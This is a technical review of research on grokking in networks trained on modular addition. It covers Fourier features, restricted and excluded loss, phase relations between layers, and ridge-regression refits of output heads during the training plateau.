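One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but the second raises the margin from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. Modulo 113, a wave of frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on all five, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

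### The head's share of the algorithm

In f(x) = Wφ(x), the features φ(x) depend on a and b but not on the candidate answer c, which only selects a row of the head W. The factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) must therefore come from the head. A change of basis can mix these factors but cannot move them into the features.

The features and the head must also use the same frequency. Suppose the features hold the waves of a + b at frequency 1, while the head holds the waves of c at frequency 2. The score of answer c is then cos(72° × (a + b − 2c)). For the pair (2, 4), the highest-scoring answer is 3, because 2 × 3 and 2 + 4 are both 6. This network would be correct only when the sum has remainder 0, which is true of one pair in five, even though a head refitted to the same features would solve the task.

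Nanda and colleagues found the head's waves in the weights. They multiplied the unembedding by the preceding matrix, which carries the hidden neurons' output, to get a single map from neurons to logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine in c for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this map with an error below 0.55 percent of its size. They then combined the neurons' activity using the weights attached to each wave, and the matching wave of a + b explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation in the result.

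They then tested whether the network relied on these ten directions. Keeping only the neurons' activity along them halved the held-out loss. Removing that activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Four other training runs produced the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. Networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), trained modulo 31 with a standard optimizer, needed more frequencies, on average 6.7 of the 15 possible, to recover 95 percent of their held-out accuracy.

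### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five key frequencies, they could ask how much earlier checkpoints depended on them. They computed the logits for all 12,769 pairs and wrote each logit as a sum of waves in a and b. This is a two-dimensional Fourier transform, and it loses nothing, since adding all the waves back together restores the logits exactly. They then defined two measures:

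- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except the constant term and the cosines and sines of w(a+b) at the key frequencies. It is low if these waves alone give the right answers.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the waves at the key frequencies. It is high if the network needs these waves to answer its training pairs.

A memorized solution should spread over many frequencies, so deleting five of them should do little harm. In the fully trained network, deleting every frequency except those five lowered the loss by 70 percent.

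Both losses could be computed only after the run, because they depend on the key frequencies, which differ from one run to the next. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
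|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls with the training loss | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls sharply |

During circuit formation, the training loss stayed flat while the excluded loss rose. The network still answered its training pairs correctly, but it relied increasingly on the key frequencies to do so. Held-out accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, when the network lost its memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute both circuit formation and cleanup to weight decay, which favours the Fourier solution because it needs smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. Memorization was complete by about step 1,400 in all five runs, but the timing of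 the later phases varied.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account for two-layer networks. It also divides grokking into three stages, in which weight decay prunes unneeded frequencies from an initially distorted Fourier solution.

### What the phases imply for the head and the features

Both losses are computed from the logits, so they measure the head and the features together. They still give some information about the head. The Fourier filter works across the table of a and b, while the head applies the same weights to every pair. Filtering the logits therefore gives the same result as filtering each feature and then applying the unchanged head:

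filter(Wφ) = W filter(φ).

If restricted accuracy is high at a checkpoint, the head already turns the key waves in the features into correct answers. The held-out errors then come from everything else in the features, which the head also passes on to the logits. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy during training.

Training can remove these errors in two ways. The unwanted parts of the features can shrink, which would be a feature change, or the head can rotate until it no longer responds to them, which would be a late change in the head. The restricted loss would fall in both cases.

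The weights do not settle the question either. Nanda and colleagues measured how concentrated the embedding's size was on a few frequencies, and did the same for the map from neurons to logits. Both became sharply more concentrated during cleanup. The embedding is part of the features, so the features changed at least partly during that phase. The map from neurons to logits combines the unembedding with the matrix before it, which is also part of the features, so the map could have become more concentrated without any change in the head.

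A refitted head would be a better test because it would not have the filter's main advantage, a list of key frequencies taken from the finished network. Later experiments either put ideal waves into the weights of ReLU networks or refitted heads using only chosen frequencies.

### Keeping every addition frequency averages over the answers

High accuracy after filtering is weaker evidence than it seems. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi show why in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*. They show that keeping the waves of every frequency that depend only on a + b is the same as replacing each pair's logits with their average over all pairs with the same sum.

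To see this, write a general wave as exp(2πi(ka + lb)/p), with frequency k in a and l in b. The pairs (a + t, b − t), for t from 0 to p − 1, are exactly the p pairs with the same sum as (a, b). Averaging the wave over them gives

exp(2πi(ka + lb)/p) × (1/p) Σ_t exp(2πi(k − l)t/p).

If k = l, every term in the last sum is 1, so the average is 1 and the wave is unchanged. If k and l differ, the terms are evenly spaced around a circle and cancel, so the wave disappears. Since the logits are sums of waves, averaging them over pairs with the same sum keeps only the waves with k = l, which depend only on a + b.

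The filter thus groups the pairs by their right answer, which is what the network was supposed to learn. It also averages the logits of training pairs with those of held-out pairs. For example, a lookup table modulo 5 might give a logit of 1 to the right answer on its training pairs and 0 everywhere else. If (3, 3) is a training pair and the other four pairs with remainder 1, including (2, 4), are held out, the table's logits for (2, 4) are all 0. Filtering replaces them with the average over all five pairs, which is 1/5 for answer 1 and 0 for the others, so (2, 4) now gets the right answer from (3, 3).

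Janati and colleagues ran this control modulo 113 with 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 held-out pairs. Before filtering, the lookup table got 0.8 to 0.9 percent of held-out pairs right, which is about chance. After filtering, it got 100 percent right in all five random splits. This requires only that every sum appear at least once among the training pairs, which is nearly certain with about 34 pairs per sum.

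The same problem affects a real network. In one transformer that Janati and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, held-out accuracy was 0.3 percent at step 3,000, but accuracy over the whole table was 95 percent when they kept only the addition frequencies. A lookup table would have scored even higher, so this result doesn't prove that the network had learned addition 34,000 steps before it generalized.

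### Filters that keep only a few frequencies

Restricted loss keeps five frequencies rather than all 56, so the objection does not apply to it in quite the same form. Keeping a few frequencies of a + b amounts to averaging over pairs with the same sum and then blurring the result across neighbouring sums. For the lookup table, the filtered logit of answer c on a pair with sum s is

(n_c / p²) × (1 + 2 Σ_k cos(2πk(s − c)/p)),

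where n_c is the number of training pairs with answer c and the sum runs over the frequencies kept. Apart from the constant and the factor n_c, this is the score from the Fourier algorithm. The filter therefore produces the algorithm's characteristic pattern from a table that does not contain it.

Differences in the counts n_c cause the remaining errors. If every answer had equally many training pairs, a single frequency would give perfect accuracy, because the cosine is highest at c = s. Janati and colleagues confirmed this with a lookup table whose entries they rescaled to cancel the differences in n_c. In the ordinary table, a wrong answer with many training pairs can score higher than a right answer with few. Keeping the five lowest frequencies gave only 24 to 29 percent held-out accuracy, because low frequencies barely distinguish an answer from its neighbours. Keeping the five strongest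 instead gave 64 to 87 percent. In theory all frequencies are equally strong in this table, so rounding errors determined which five ranked highest.

Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies separate the answers well. The bracketed term in the formula is 11 for the right answer and at most about 6.2 for a wrong one. A lookup table restricted to these frequencies would therefore choose a wrong answer only if that answer had about 1.8 times as many training pairs as the right one, which is rare when the counts are around 34 and typically vary by about 5. Such a table would get nearly all held-out pairs right, so high restricted accuracy does not show that a circuit has formed.

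A simple table can produce high restricted accuracy more easily than low restricted loss. By the same formula, filtering reduces the right answer's logit to about 3 percent of the table's original entry. Unless the entries are very large, the filtered logits are almost equal and the loss stays near that of a uniform guess. The fall in restricted loss before the jump therefore required much stronger waves than a simple table would supply.

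The excluded loss provides the strongest evidence of hidden progress. Janati and colleagues deleted every addition frequency from a lookup table and found that it still answered all its training pairs correctly, because the right answer's logit fell only from 1 to about 0.7. In Nanda and colleagues' network, deleting just five frequencies raised the training loss by increasing amounts during the plateau. The deleted waves depend only on a + b, so they contribute equally to a training pair and a held-out pair with the same sum. Therefore, well before held-out accuracy rose, a substantial part of the network's logits favoured the right answer on held-out pairs too. This result does not rely on averages that reveal the answer.

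We can roughly judge the size of this part from Janati and colleagues' own run. They measured the share of the features' variation that lay in addition frequencies, excluding the constant term. They also measured the network's accuracy when they kept only the five strongest of these frequencies at each checkpoint.

| Step | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy with the five strongest addition frequencies | Share of variation in all addition frequencies |
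|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 0.3% | 19% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 2% | 71% | 11% |
| 37,000 | 100% | 100% | 71% |

The 71 percent accuracy at step 30,000 is weak evidence because a lookup table could reach it. The share of variation is more informative. Most of the growth in the addition frequencies happened near the jump, which suggests that the features were changing a lot at that time. However, the measured size of that growth depends on the basis.

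A stricter filter would average only over other held-out pairs with the same sum. The lookup table gives zeros on all of these, so it would no longer have an advantage. Janati and colleagues applied this filter to five networks that had already generalized, at checkpoints just before a later collapse, and measured 98 to 100 percent accuracy. They did not apply it to the checkpoint at step 3,000, which would have shown whether the 95 percent came from memorized pairs.

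### Hidden units that agree on a frequency

Measurements of the hidden units do not involve the output head, so they avoid one limit of the restricted and excluded losses. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) averaged each unit's activity over all inputs with the same answer, found each unit's strongest frequency in these averages, and counted the units that shared the most common one. The resulting score is near 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and the units count as synchronized when it reaches 0.5.

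According to *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), the first version of Sivasankar's work found that synchronization in modular addition came about 1,700 steps before the jump in accuracy on average, with a range of roughly 500 to 3,000 steps. Sivasankar has since withdrawn the claim that synchronization causes grokking, because his experiment changed the weight decay and did not manipulate synchronization itself. He has not re-examined the timing on addition, so the 1,700-step figure is weak evidence.

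The current version studies multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113 in two-layer transformers. Multiplication becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 5, for example, 2 is 2¹ and 4 is 2², so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 2³, which is 3. Sivasankar listed the answers in the order of their exponents and looked for waves along that list. In 47 of 60 runs, the units synchronized during the plateau and stayed synchronized for at least 500 steps. Synchronization preceded the jump in accuracy by an average of 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps for the three moduli, respectively.

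This lead is weak evidence of a working circuit, as Sivasankar himself argues. In all 179 runs that grokked across his tasks, the network memorized its training set before accuracy jumped, on average by a wider margin than synchronization did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore precede grokking. Within a task, the time of synchronization also barely predicted the time of the jump, with a rank correlation of 0.18.

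Here too, averaging over inputs with the same answer produces some agreement before any training. Untrained networks had mean scores of 0.12 to 0.15, while random noise rarely exceeded 0.03. But the averaging cannot explain the whole result. Sivasankar also scored the same averages with the answers in their natural order and in random orders, and the order of exponents reached the threshold first in 59 of 60 networks. It usually still came first when he required each ordering's score to rise by the same amount above its untrained level.

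The synchronized units are in the first of the two layers, some distance before φ(x). In a single earlier run on modular addition, removing this layer's hidden units lowered accuracy by only 12 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. The units may therefore synchronize alongside the main computation without performing it. Their early synchronization suggests that something on the feature side changes during the plateau, but does not show whether an output head could use the change.

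### Compression that continues after the jump

Truong found that the embedding keeps simplifying long after the network generalizes. He measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embedding varies appreciably. An embedding made up of five frequencies at equal strength would have an effective rank of 10, because each frequency contributes one direction for its cosine and one for its sine.

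In multilayer networks trained on addition modulo 59 with the overall size of the weights held fixed, the effective rank in the fastest-grokking runs fell from about 50 at the jump in test accuracy to about 7 at the end of training. The median delay between the jump and the end of this compression was 18,000 steps, about as long as the network had taken to generalize. The drop was smaller in transformers, where the effective ranks of the embedding and unembedding at the jump were typically 1.3 to 1.5 times their final values.

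How much compression remains after the jump depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalization, a step that rescales the internal state to a standard size, 87 percent of the compression was complete by the jump. Adding only layer normalization reduced this to 25 percent, though Truong compared few training runs. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had no layer normalization, which fits their finding that cleanup and the jump happened together.

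*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) reports that dimensionality collapsed before grokking in every setting tested. This need not contradict Truong, since compression can begin well before grokking and finish well after it. In Truong's transformers with layer normalization, most of the embedding's compression came after grokking, so it cannot explain why they generalized.

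## Replacing learned weights with ideal waves in a network that has only memorized

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) looked for a hidden solution in the weights of networks that had memorized their training pairs but got almost every held-out pair wrong. When he replaced the learned weights with ideal waves, the networks answered most held-out pairs correctly. He concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already in the network.

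Swaroop's networks learn addition modulo 97 with one hidden layer of 256 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. They train on 30 percent of the 9,409 possible pairs with the AdamW optimizer and a weight decay of 1.0. He trained 15 networks at each of seven levels of label noise, from 0 to 30 percent. At the highest level, 30 percent of the training pairs have random answers, which a network can only memorize.

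### The phase relation

Each hidden neuron has three lists of 97 weights, one list for the values of a, one for the values of b, and one for the answers c. The first two lists determine the feature that the neuron computes, and the third is its column in the output head. After grokking, the three lists of a typical neuron are waves of the same frequency. Each wave is shifted by an angle called its phase, written φ_a, φ_b or φ_out (distinct from the features φ(x)).

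Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed why the three phases have to fit together, using neurons that square their input. Suppose the input weights are cos(wa + φ_a) and cos(wb + φ_b), where w is the frequency as an angle. Squaring their sum gives several terms, including cos(w(a + b) + φ_a + φ_b). Multiplying this term by the output weight cos(wc + φ_out) gives, among other things,

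½ cos(w(a + b − c) + φ_a + φ_b − φ_out).

If φ_out = φ_a + φ_b, the phases drop out of this term, which is then highest at the right answer in every neuron. The other terms keep phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they mostly cancel when the head adds up many neurons. The phases in Gromov's trained networks approximately satisfied φ_out = φ_a + φ_b.

Renumbering the neurons or rescaling them by positive factors, the changes of basis that a ReLU layer generally allows, does not affect the relation. But the relation connects the features to the head and is not a property of either one alone.

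### How Swaroop rebuilds a network

The procedure has four steps:

1. A Fourier transform splits the neuron's weights into 48 frequencies, and Swaroop picks the dominant one.
2. He reads off the phases φ_a, φ_b and φ_out.
3. He replaces the input weights with square waves, which are +1 where the corresponding cosine is positive and −1 where it is negative, and the output weights with a cosine.
4. He gives every wave a height of 1, sets all biases to zero and tests the network without further training.

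He chose square waves because each input weight in his ReLU networks is close to one of two values once the networks generalize. The exact shape matters little. Without label noise, cosines in both layers give 81 percent at the early checkpoint described below, compared with 85 percent with square waves at the input.

A rebuilt neuron is active only when both of its input weights are +1, and it then adds a cosine to the logits. Swaroop calculates that its average contribution to the right answer's logit is 2/π², or about 0.20, when the phases fit exactly. The same integral with a phase error of δ gives 0.20 × cos δ. An error of 60 degrees halves the contribution, and an error of 180 degrees reverses its sign. A rebuilt network can tolerate large phase errors as long as most neurons have roughly the right phase.

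### Accuracy before and after the replacement

Swaroop rebuilt each network at two checkpoints, one at the end of training and one when training accuracy first reached 99 percent. The table gives average held-out accuracy. Guessing would score about 1 percent.

| Label noise | Network, end of training | Rebuilt, end of training | Network, at 99% training accuracy | Rebuilt, at 99% training accuracy | Same, keeping learned wave heights and biases |
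|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 0.00% | 85.2% | 55.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 61.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 57.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 46.5% |

The most striking result is the jump from 0.40 to 95.8 percent in the noisiest networks, but those networks had finished training without ever generalizing. The early checkpoints without noise are more relevant to grokking because those networks did generalize later.

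Wave structure can also keep improving with almost no gain in a network's accuracy. In the noisiest networks, the accuracy of the rebuilt versions rose from 67.6 to 95.8 percent between the two checkpoints, while the networks' own accuracy stayed below 1 percent.

As a control, Swaroop applied the procedure to random weights and got about 1 percent, so the procedure does not create the phase relation. The early result also holds for other widths and moduli, and for three other activation functions.

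Rebuilding fails for networks with the tanh activation function. They generalize with 99.6 percent accuracy, but their rebuilt versions score about 1 percent even at the end of training. Their phases obey the relation only up to half a turn, so the contributions of different neurons cancel. Setting the biases to zero may also lower the score, because tanh without a bias is an odd function. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that a trained ReLU network's accuracy drops to chance when an odd function such as x³ replaces its ReLUs. A low score after rebuilding therefore does not prove that a network lacks a solution that generalizes.

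### How much the procedure supplies

Without label noise, the memorizing networks had very little wave structure. When training accuracy reached 99 percent, no neuron passed Swaroop's threshold for periodicity, compared with about 233 of 256 at the end of training. Their weights were about as periodic as random weights. In random weights, the strongest of 48 frequencies accounts for about 9 percent of the variation on average, so rebuilding such a neuron as a single wave discards roughly nine-tenths of the variation in its input weights. The low periodicity agrees with Gromov's observation that periodic structure has not formed when a network first overfits.

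The three weight lists had the same strongest frequency in only 16 percent of neurons. This is far more than the roughly one in 2,300 expected by chance, but most neurons were still mismatched. A head that uses a different frequency from the features gives wrong answers, and rebuilding each neuron from a single frequency removes the mismatch.

The memorizing networks did have an approximate phase relation. The correlation between φ_out and φ_a + φ_b was 0.68 over all neurons, compared with 0.99 at the end of training. This relation is nearly all the procedure needs. Swaroop also built networks of 256 neurons with random phases that obeyed the relation, and they reached 98.5 percent accuracy without training.

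The procedure also made all neurons equally strong and removed their biases. When Swaroop kept the learned wave heights and biases instead (last column of the table), accuracy without noise at the early checkpoint fell from 85 to 55 percent, so about 30 percentage points came from this step. At the end of training, keeping them made almost no difference.

Swaroop's claim that the algorithm is "already there" is thus true in the weakest sense, because an analyst who knows the task can find traces of the algorithm in the weights. His experiment does not show that the network was using those traces, or that a head learned from the training labels could have used them.

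### Why memorizing aligns the phases

The phase relation can appear almost as soon as training starts. In a network with small initial weights, the first gradient steps raise a neuron's output weight for answer c if the neuron is more active than usual on training pairs with that answer. These pairs all satisfy a + b ≡ c (mod p), so if the input weights contain even a faint wave, the neuron's average activity on the pairs contains a wave in c with phase φ_a + φ_b. The output weights take on that phase while the input weights are still mostly random.

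*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves a version of this for networks that square their inputs and train on the whole table. The phases align before the weights have grown much. By the paper's formula, the sine of the phase error can fall from 1 to 0.1 while the output wave grows by a factor of about 1.8. Within each neuron, a frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the better its phases fit, so the one that starts with the best combination of the two eventually dominates. In an experiment modulo 23 that used 75 percent of the pairs for training, one frequency had begun to stand out in many neurons by the end of memorization, before weight decay pruned the others.

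*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result without assuming in advance that waves matter. For a fixed a, raising b by one also raises the answer by one, so the statistics of the full addition table consist of shifts. Waves are the patterns for which a shift changes only the phase, so each frequency can grow separately. The analysis also explains why the phase relation survives label noise. If a share α of the labels is random, the part of the early gradient that builds the waves is multiplied on average by 1 − α, so 70 percent of it remains at 30 percent noise.

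The phases therefore align partly because the network was trained on answers that follow the rule. The lookup table's entries also followed the rule, which helped a Fourier filter turn them into correct answers for held-out pairs. Swaroop's random weights were not shaped by training answers, so they are a weak control. A better control would freeze the hidden neurons at their random initial values, train only the output weights for a short time and then rebuild the network. If the rebuilt network scored well, much of the early result could come from the first few updates to the head.

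Waves also appear in networks that don't grok, so their presence alone cannot explain why other networks generalize late. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) changed the size of the initial weights so that some ReLU networks grokked modular addition and others learned it without a long delay. Both kinds ended up with Fourier features.

### Memorizing and generalizing neurons in one network

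A network can contain a working algorithm and memorized answers at the same time. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 500 squaring neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, with random labels on 35 percent of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels, including the random ones, and still answered nearly all held-out pairs correctly.

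Doshi and colleagues found two groups of neurons in their network, one with periodic weights and one without. When they removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, accuracy on the randomly labelled pairs fell while held-out accuracy stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, held-out accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the random labels.

This pruning result is stronger evidence of a working algorithm than Swaroop's, because the remaining neurons kept their learned weights. However, it comes from networks that already generalized, and it doesn't separate features from head, since removing a neuron removes both a feature and its column in the head. Swaroop's early checkpoint without noise had no periodic group of neurons to keep. His noisiest networks at the end of training would be better candidates for pruning. If removing their least periodic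 neurons raised accuracy far above 0.40 percent, the learned weights would already contain a working solution that the memorizing neurons had masked.

Weight decay changes the balance between the two groups. With enough of it, Doshi and colleagues' networks had almost no memorizing neurons left and gave the correct sums even for training pairs with random labels. In Wang and colleagues' networks, most neurons shrank towards zero while a few grew, and those few were strongly periodic. Correctly labelled pairs drove nearly all of that growth. *A Tale of Two Circuits* describes a similar pattern in sparse parity, where a few neurons grow rapidly and come to dominate the predictions while the rest slowly decay.

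### Replacing one layer at a time

Swaroop's results do not fit the simple form of either explanation of grokking. He reads the phases φ_out from the output weights, so the head of a memorizing network already contains useful phases. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the head starts to use the solution only late. But the input weights are still mostly noise during memorization, so it is not clear that the features are ready.

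Because he replaces both layers at once, the gain in accuracy could come from cleaner features, a cleaner head or the combination. Two more experiments on the same early checkpoints could show which.

| Replacement | If held-out accuracy becomes high | If it stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal input weights, learned output weights | The head was already good enough for clean features, so the features were holding the network back | The learned head is too noisy or poorly aligned even for clean features |
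| Learned input weights, ideal output weights | A linear head can already get the answers from the features, which favours the late-readout explanation | This particular head cannot use the features, though another might |

In the second experiment, the analyst should set φ_out to φ_a + φ_b instead of reading it from the learned head, because phase errors in that head could make good features look bad. A high score would still be weaker support for late readout than a high score from a head fitted only to training labels, because the analyst would have used knowledge of the task to build the ideal head.

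If replacing either layer alone were enough for high accuracy, the experiment would not identify either layer as the cause of the delay. If neither replacement were enough alone, the high accuracy of the fully rebuilt networks would depend on replacing both the features and the head.

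## Fitting a new output head to the features during the plateau

Swaroop needed to know how addition works to build his ideal waves. Refitting a head doesn't require that knowledge, because the head learns from the training labels alone. In 2026, two groups refitted heads for modular addition. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that refitted heads could generalize thousands of updates before the network did, while Janati and colleagues found that heads fitted shortly after memorization did not generalize. Both can be right, because they looked at different parts of the plateau. The groups also fitted their heads differently, and the fitting method alone can reverse the result.

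### Ridge regression on frozen features

Let H be a table with one row of features φ(x) for each training pair, and let T be a table with the matching targets. Each row of T has a target of 1 − 1/p for the right answer and −1/p for every other answer. Ridge regression finds the new head B, with one column per answer, that minimizes

‖HB − T‖² + τ‖B‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the training pairs. The second penalizes large weights, and the number τ sets how strongly. The solution is

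B = (HᵀH + τI)⁻¹HᵀT,

and the prediction for a held-out pair x is the answer with the highest score in φ(x)ᵀB. The same scores can also be written as

φ(x)ᵀHᵀ(HHᵀ + τI)⁻¹T.

Here φ(x)ᵀHᵀ is a list of dot products between the held-out pair's features and those of every training pair. The scores are therefore a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that depend on how similar the features are.

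A small invented example has two features and two possible answers, coded +1 and −1. The training examples are (2, 1) with target +1 and (1, −1) with target −1. The held-out example is (4, −1), with correct answer −1. The second feature equals the answer, and the first is a distraction. HᵀH has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2), and HᵀT is (1, 2).

| Penalty τ | Weights of the new head | Score on the held-out example |
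|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 1 | (0.06, 0.65) | −0.41 |
| 10 | (0.06, 0.16) | +0.06 |

With a penalty of 10, the head still gets both training examples right but gets the held-out one wrong. Shrinking the features has the same effect as raising the penalty. If training divided both features by 10, a penalty of 0.1 would give the same predictions as a penalty of 10 does here. A refit can therefore succeed at one checkpoint and fail at another just because the features changed size.

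### Refitted heads that generalize before the network

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31. Each network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLUs and trained on its own random 80 percent of the pairs. They chose the settings and the window to study, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before starting these runs. By update 1,085, every network had fitted its training pairs and continued to fit them. Within the window, the training loss varied by only 6.3 to 7.8 percent, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent.

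The head was refitted every 500 updates, with τ equal to 0.001 times the number of training pairs. By update 6,000, the refitted heads scored above 70 percent, while the networks' own heads scored at most 5.7 percent. The refitted heads reached 90 percent at update 6,500 in every run, and the networks reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. These results contradict the feature-change explanation's prediction that refitted heads improve only when the network does.

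A late readout does not explain the whole delay either. Heads refitted to features from earlier in training scored below 10 percent, so the features first had to become usable. If we divide the delay at the point where refitted heads generalize, the features account for roughly half to two-thirds of it.

Whether the head accounts for the remainder is less clear, because the features kept changing. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured this change with the Fourier fraction, the share of the features' variation that depends only on a + b. To compute it, they averaged each feature over all pairs with the same sum, subtracted the feature's overall mean, and summed the squares over all pairs and features. They then divided by the features' total squared variation around their means. The fraction is 1 if every feature depends only on a + b, and it averages 1/(p + 1) for a random direction, or about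 0.03 for p = 31.

The fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 over the window. This is far below 1, but even an ideal network can have a low fraction. If its neurons square their input, like Gromov's, they also produce waves in 2a, 2b and a − b, so the fraction is only 0.4.

Between 61 and 75 percent of the rise in the Fourier fraction came after the training loss peaked, when the networks' own accuracy also rose. Accuracy may have risen because the head learned to use features that were already good enough, or because the features became clean enough for a head that barely changed. Freezing the features at update 6,500 and training only the head would help distinguish these explanations.

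### A change in size or a change in direction

The Fourier fraction rose mostly because other variation disappeared. The variation that depended on a + b grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3, while the total variation fell to about a fifth of its initial value. The penalty stayed the same, so by the end of the window it acted roughly five times as strongly on the smaller features. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge that their refits do not separate changes in the features' direction from changes in size.

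Another of their experiments partly addresses this. They trained networks on about half of the table modulo 101 and scaled the refit's penalty with the squared size of the features, so that shrinking all the features uniformly had no effect on the refit. The refitted heads scored at most 10 percent at update 1,000. At update 40,000 they scored 100 percent, while the networks' own heads scored only 25 to 47 percent. A change in the features' overall size cannot explain the refitted heads' improvement.

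However, these networks were not on an ordinary plateau. They had fitted only 76 to 84 percent of their training pairs when the refitted heads reached 10 percent, and their own heads learned very slowly. In two further runs with the head almost frozen, the refitted heads stayed below 1 percent and the networks fitted fewer than half of their training pairs. In this setup, the features became useful only when the head was learning too.

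### What the theorems say about a successful or failed refit

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that a refitted head can generalize first. Their theorem puts each pair in the training set with probability 4/5 and lets one choose a positive loss level and a number of updates J, at least 30. For a large enough prime and most such training sets, there are starting weights from which four things happen:

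- The network gets every training pair right throughout, and its loss stays within 5 percent of the chosen level.
- The Fourier fraction rises at every update.
- The refitted head gets nearly all held-out pairs right from the first update onward.
- The network's own head gets nearly all of them wrong until update J, when it gets nearly all of them right.

In the proof, the network's head takes only small steps, and the network's accuracy rises mainly because its features change. So even when a refitted head is far more accurate than the network's own, the network may not generalize by moving its head towards the refitted one. The refit therefore does not prove the late-readout explanation.

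The construction is also far from an ordinary network, since it needs p²(p − 1)² hidden units (864,900 for p = 31) and starting weights built from the training data. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do not state in the theorem how large the prime must be, and they have not proved that training from random weights ever reaches such a starting point.

A second theorem shows how refitting the head can miss a solution. It applies when p is a prime of at least 101 and the training set contains all pairs (a, b) for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, and no others. Some hidden units contribute correctly to the answers from the start, but other units outweigh them on held-out pairs. Early in training, the network and the refitted head both get every held-out pair wrong. Once the interfering units decay, the network gets every held-out pair right.

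The proof first covers a run with a frozen head, then extends the result to a head that takes small steps. The useful units stay the same throughout the frozen-head run. A ridge refit can therefore score zero even though the units that will later produce the right answers are already working.

### Larger primes, deeper networks and the optimizer

In a larger set of experiments, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 160 networks with three or four hidden layers on arithmetic modulo 47 or 61, using 50 to 80 percent of the pairs. In all 16 settings, the refitted head typically reached 50 percent held-out accuracy before the network did. The median lead ranged from 1,200 to 9,500 updates, or about 4 to 14 percent of the time the network took to reach 90 percent. Most of the delay in these deeper networks therefore came before a ridge refit could generalize.

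The refitted head can lead even when training loss is low. The loss was near 1.5 in the networks modulo 31, but only about 0.03 when networks with three hidden layers, trained on half of the pairs with p = 47, reached 50 percent held-out accuracy. In those networks, the refitted head was still ahead by a median of 4,700 updates.

The order is less clear in some sets of runs. None of 120 networks with three to five hidden layers, trained on arithmetic modulo 31, met a stricter criterion that required the refitted head to reach 90 percent accuracy before the network did, during a stretch of nearly constant loss. The criterion had several other conditions, so failing it does not mean that the network reached 90 percent first. But Kumar and Sankaranarayanan say that their experiments with deeper networks do not establish a uniform order.

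All of these experiments used an unusual optimizer. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, but this optimizer moves each layer a fixed distance at every update. In the hidden layers, it also spreads the movement equally across the gradient's independent directions. Features can therefore keep changing quickly after the network has fitted its training pairs.

The settings for the main runs were chosen from 12 combinations using held-out accuracy. The 20 runs were new, so they fairly test the chosen settings, but they do not show how common the result is under other settings. The networks also started with unusually large first-layer weights, which weight decay then shrank. This may explain much of the early variation that had to disappear.

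### The fitting method reverses the order in a transformer

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also refitted heads in one-block transformers similar to the one Nanda and colleagues studied. A held-out pair such as (5, 9) is easy if its mirror, (9, 5), is in the training set, because both have the same answer. When the transformers trained modulo 113 first fitted all their training pairs, they got 28 percent of these easy pairs right, compared with 0.06 percent of the other held-out pairs. The table therefore covers only held-out pairs whose mirrors were also held out.

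It gives the median number of updates by which each method reached 50 percent accuracy before the network did. A negative number means the network reached it first.

| Method | p = 61 | p = 89 | p = 113 | p = 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge refit, all frequencies | −680 | −780 | −1,310 | −1,510 |
| Ridge refit, 8 strongest frequencies | +800 | +560 | +860 | +1,180 |
| Network's own logits, same 8 frequencies | +760 | +520 | +810 | +1,060 |
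| Logistic regression | +20 | +20 | +30 | +60 |

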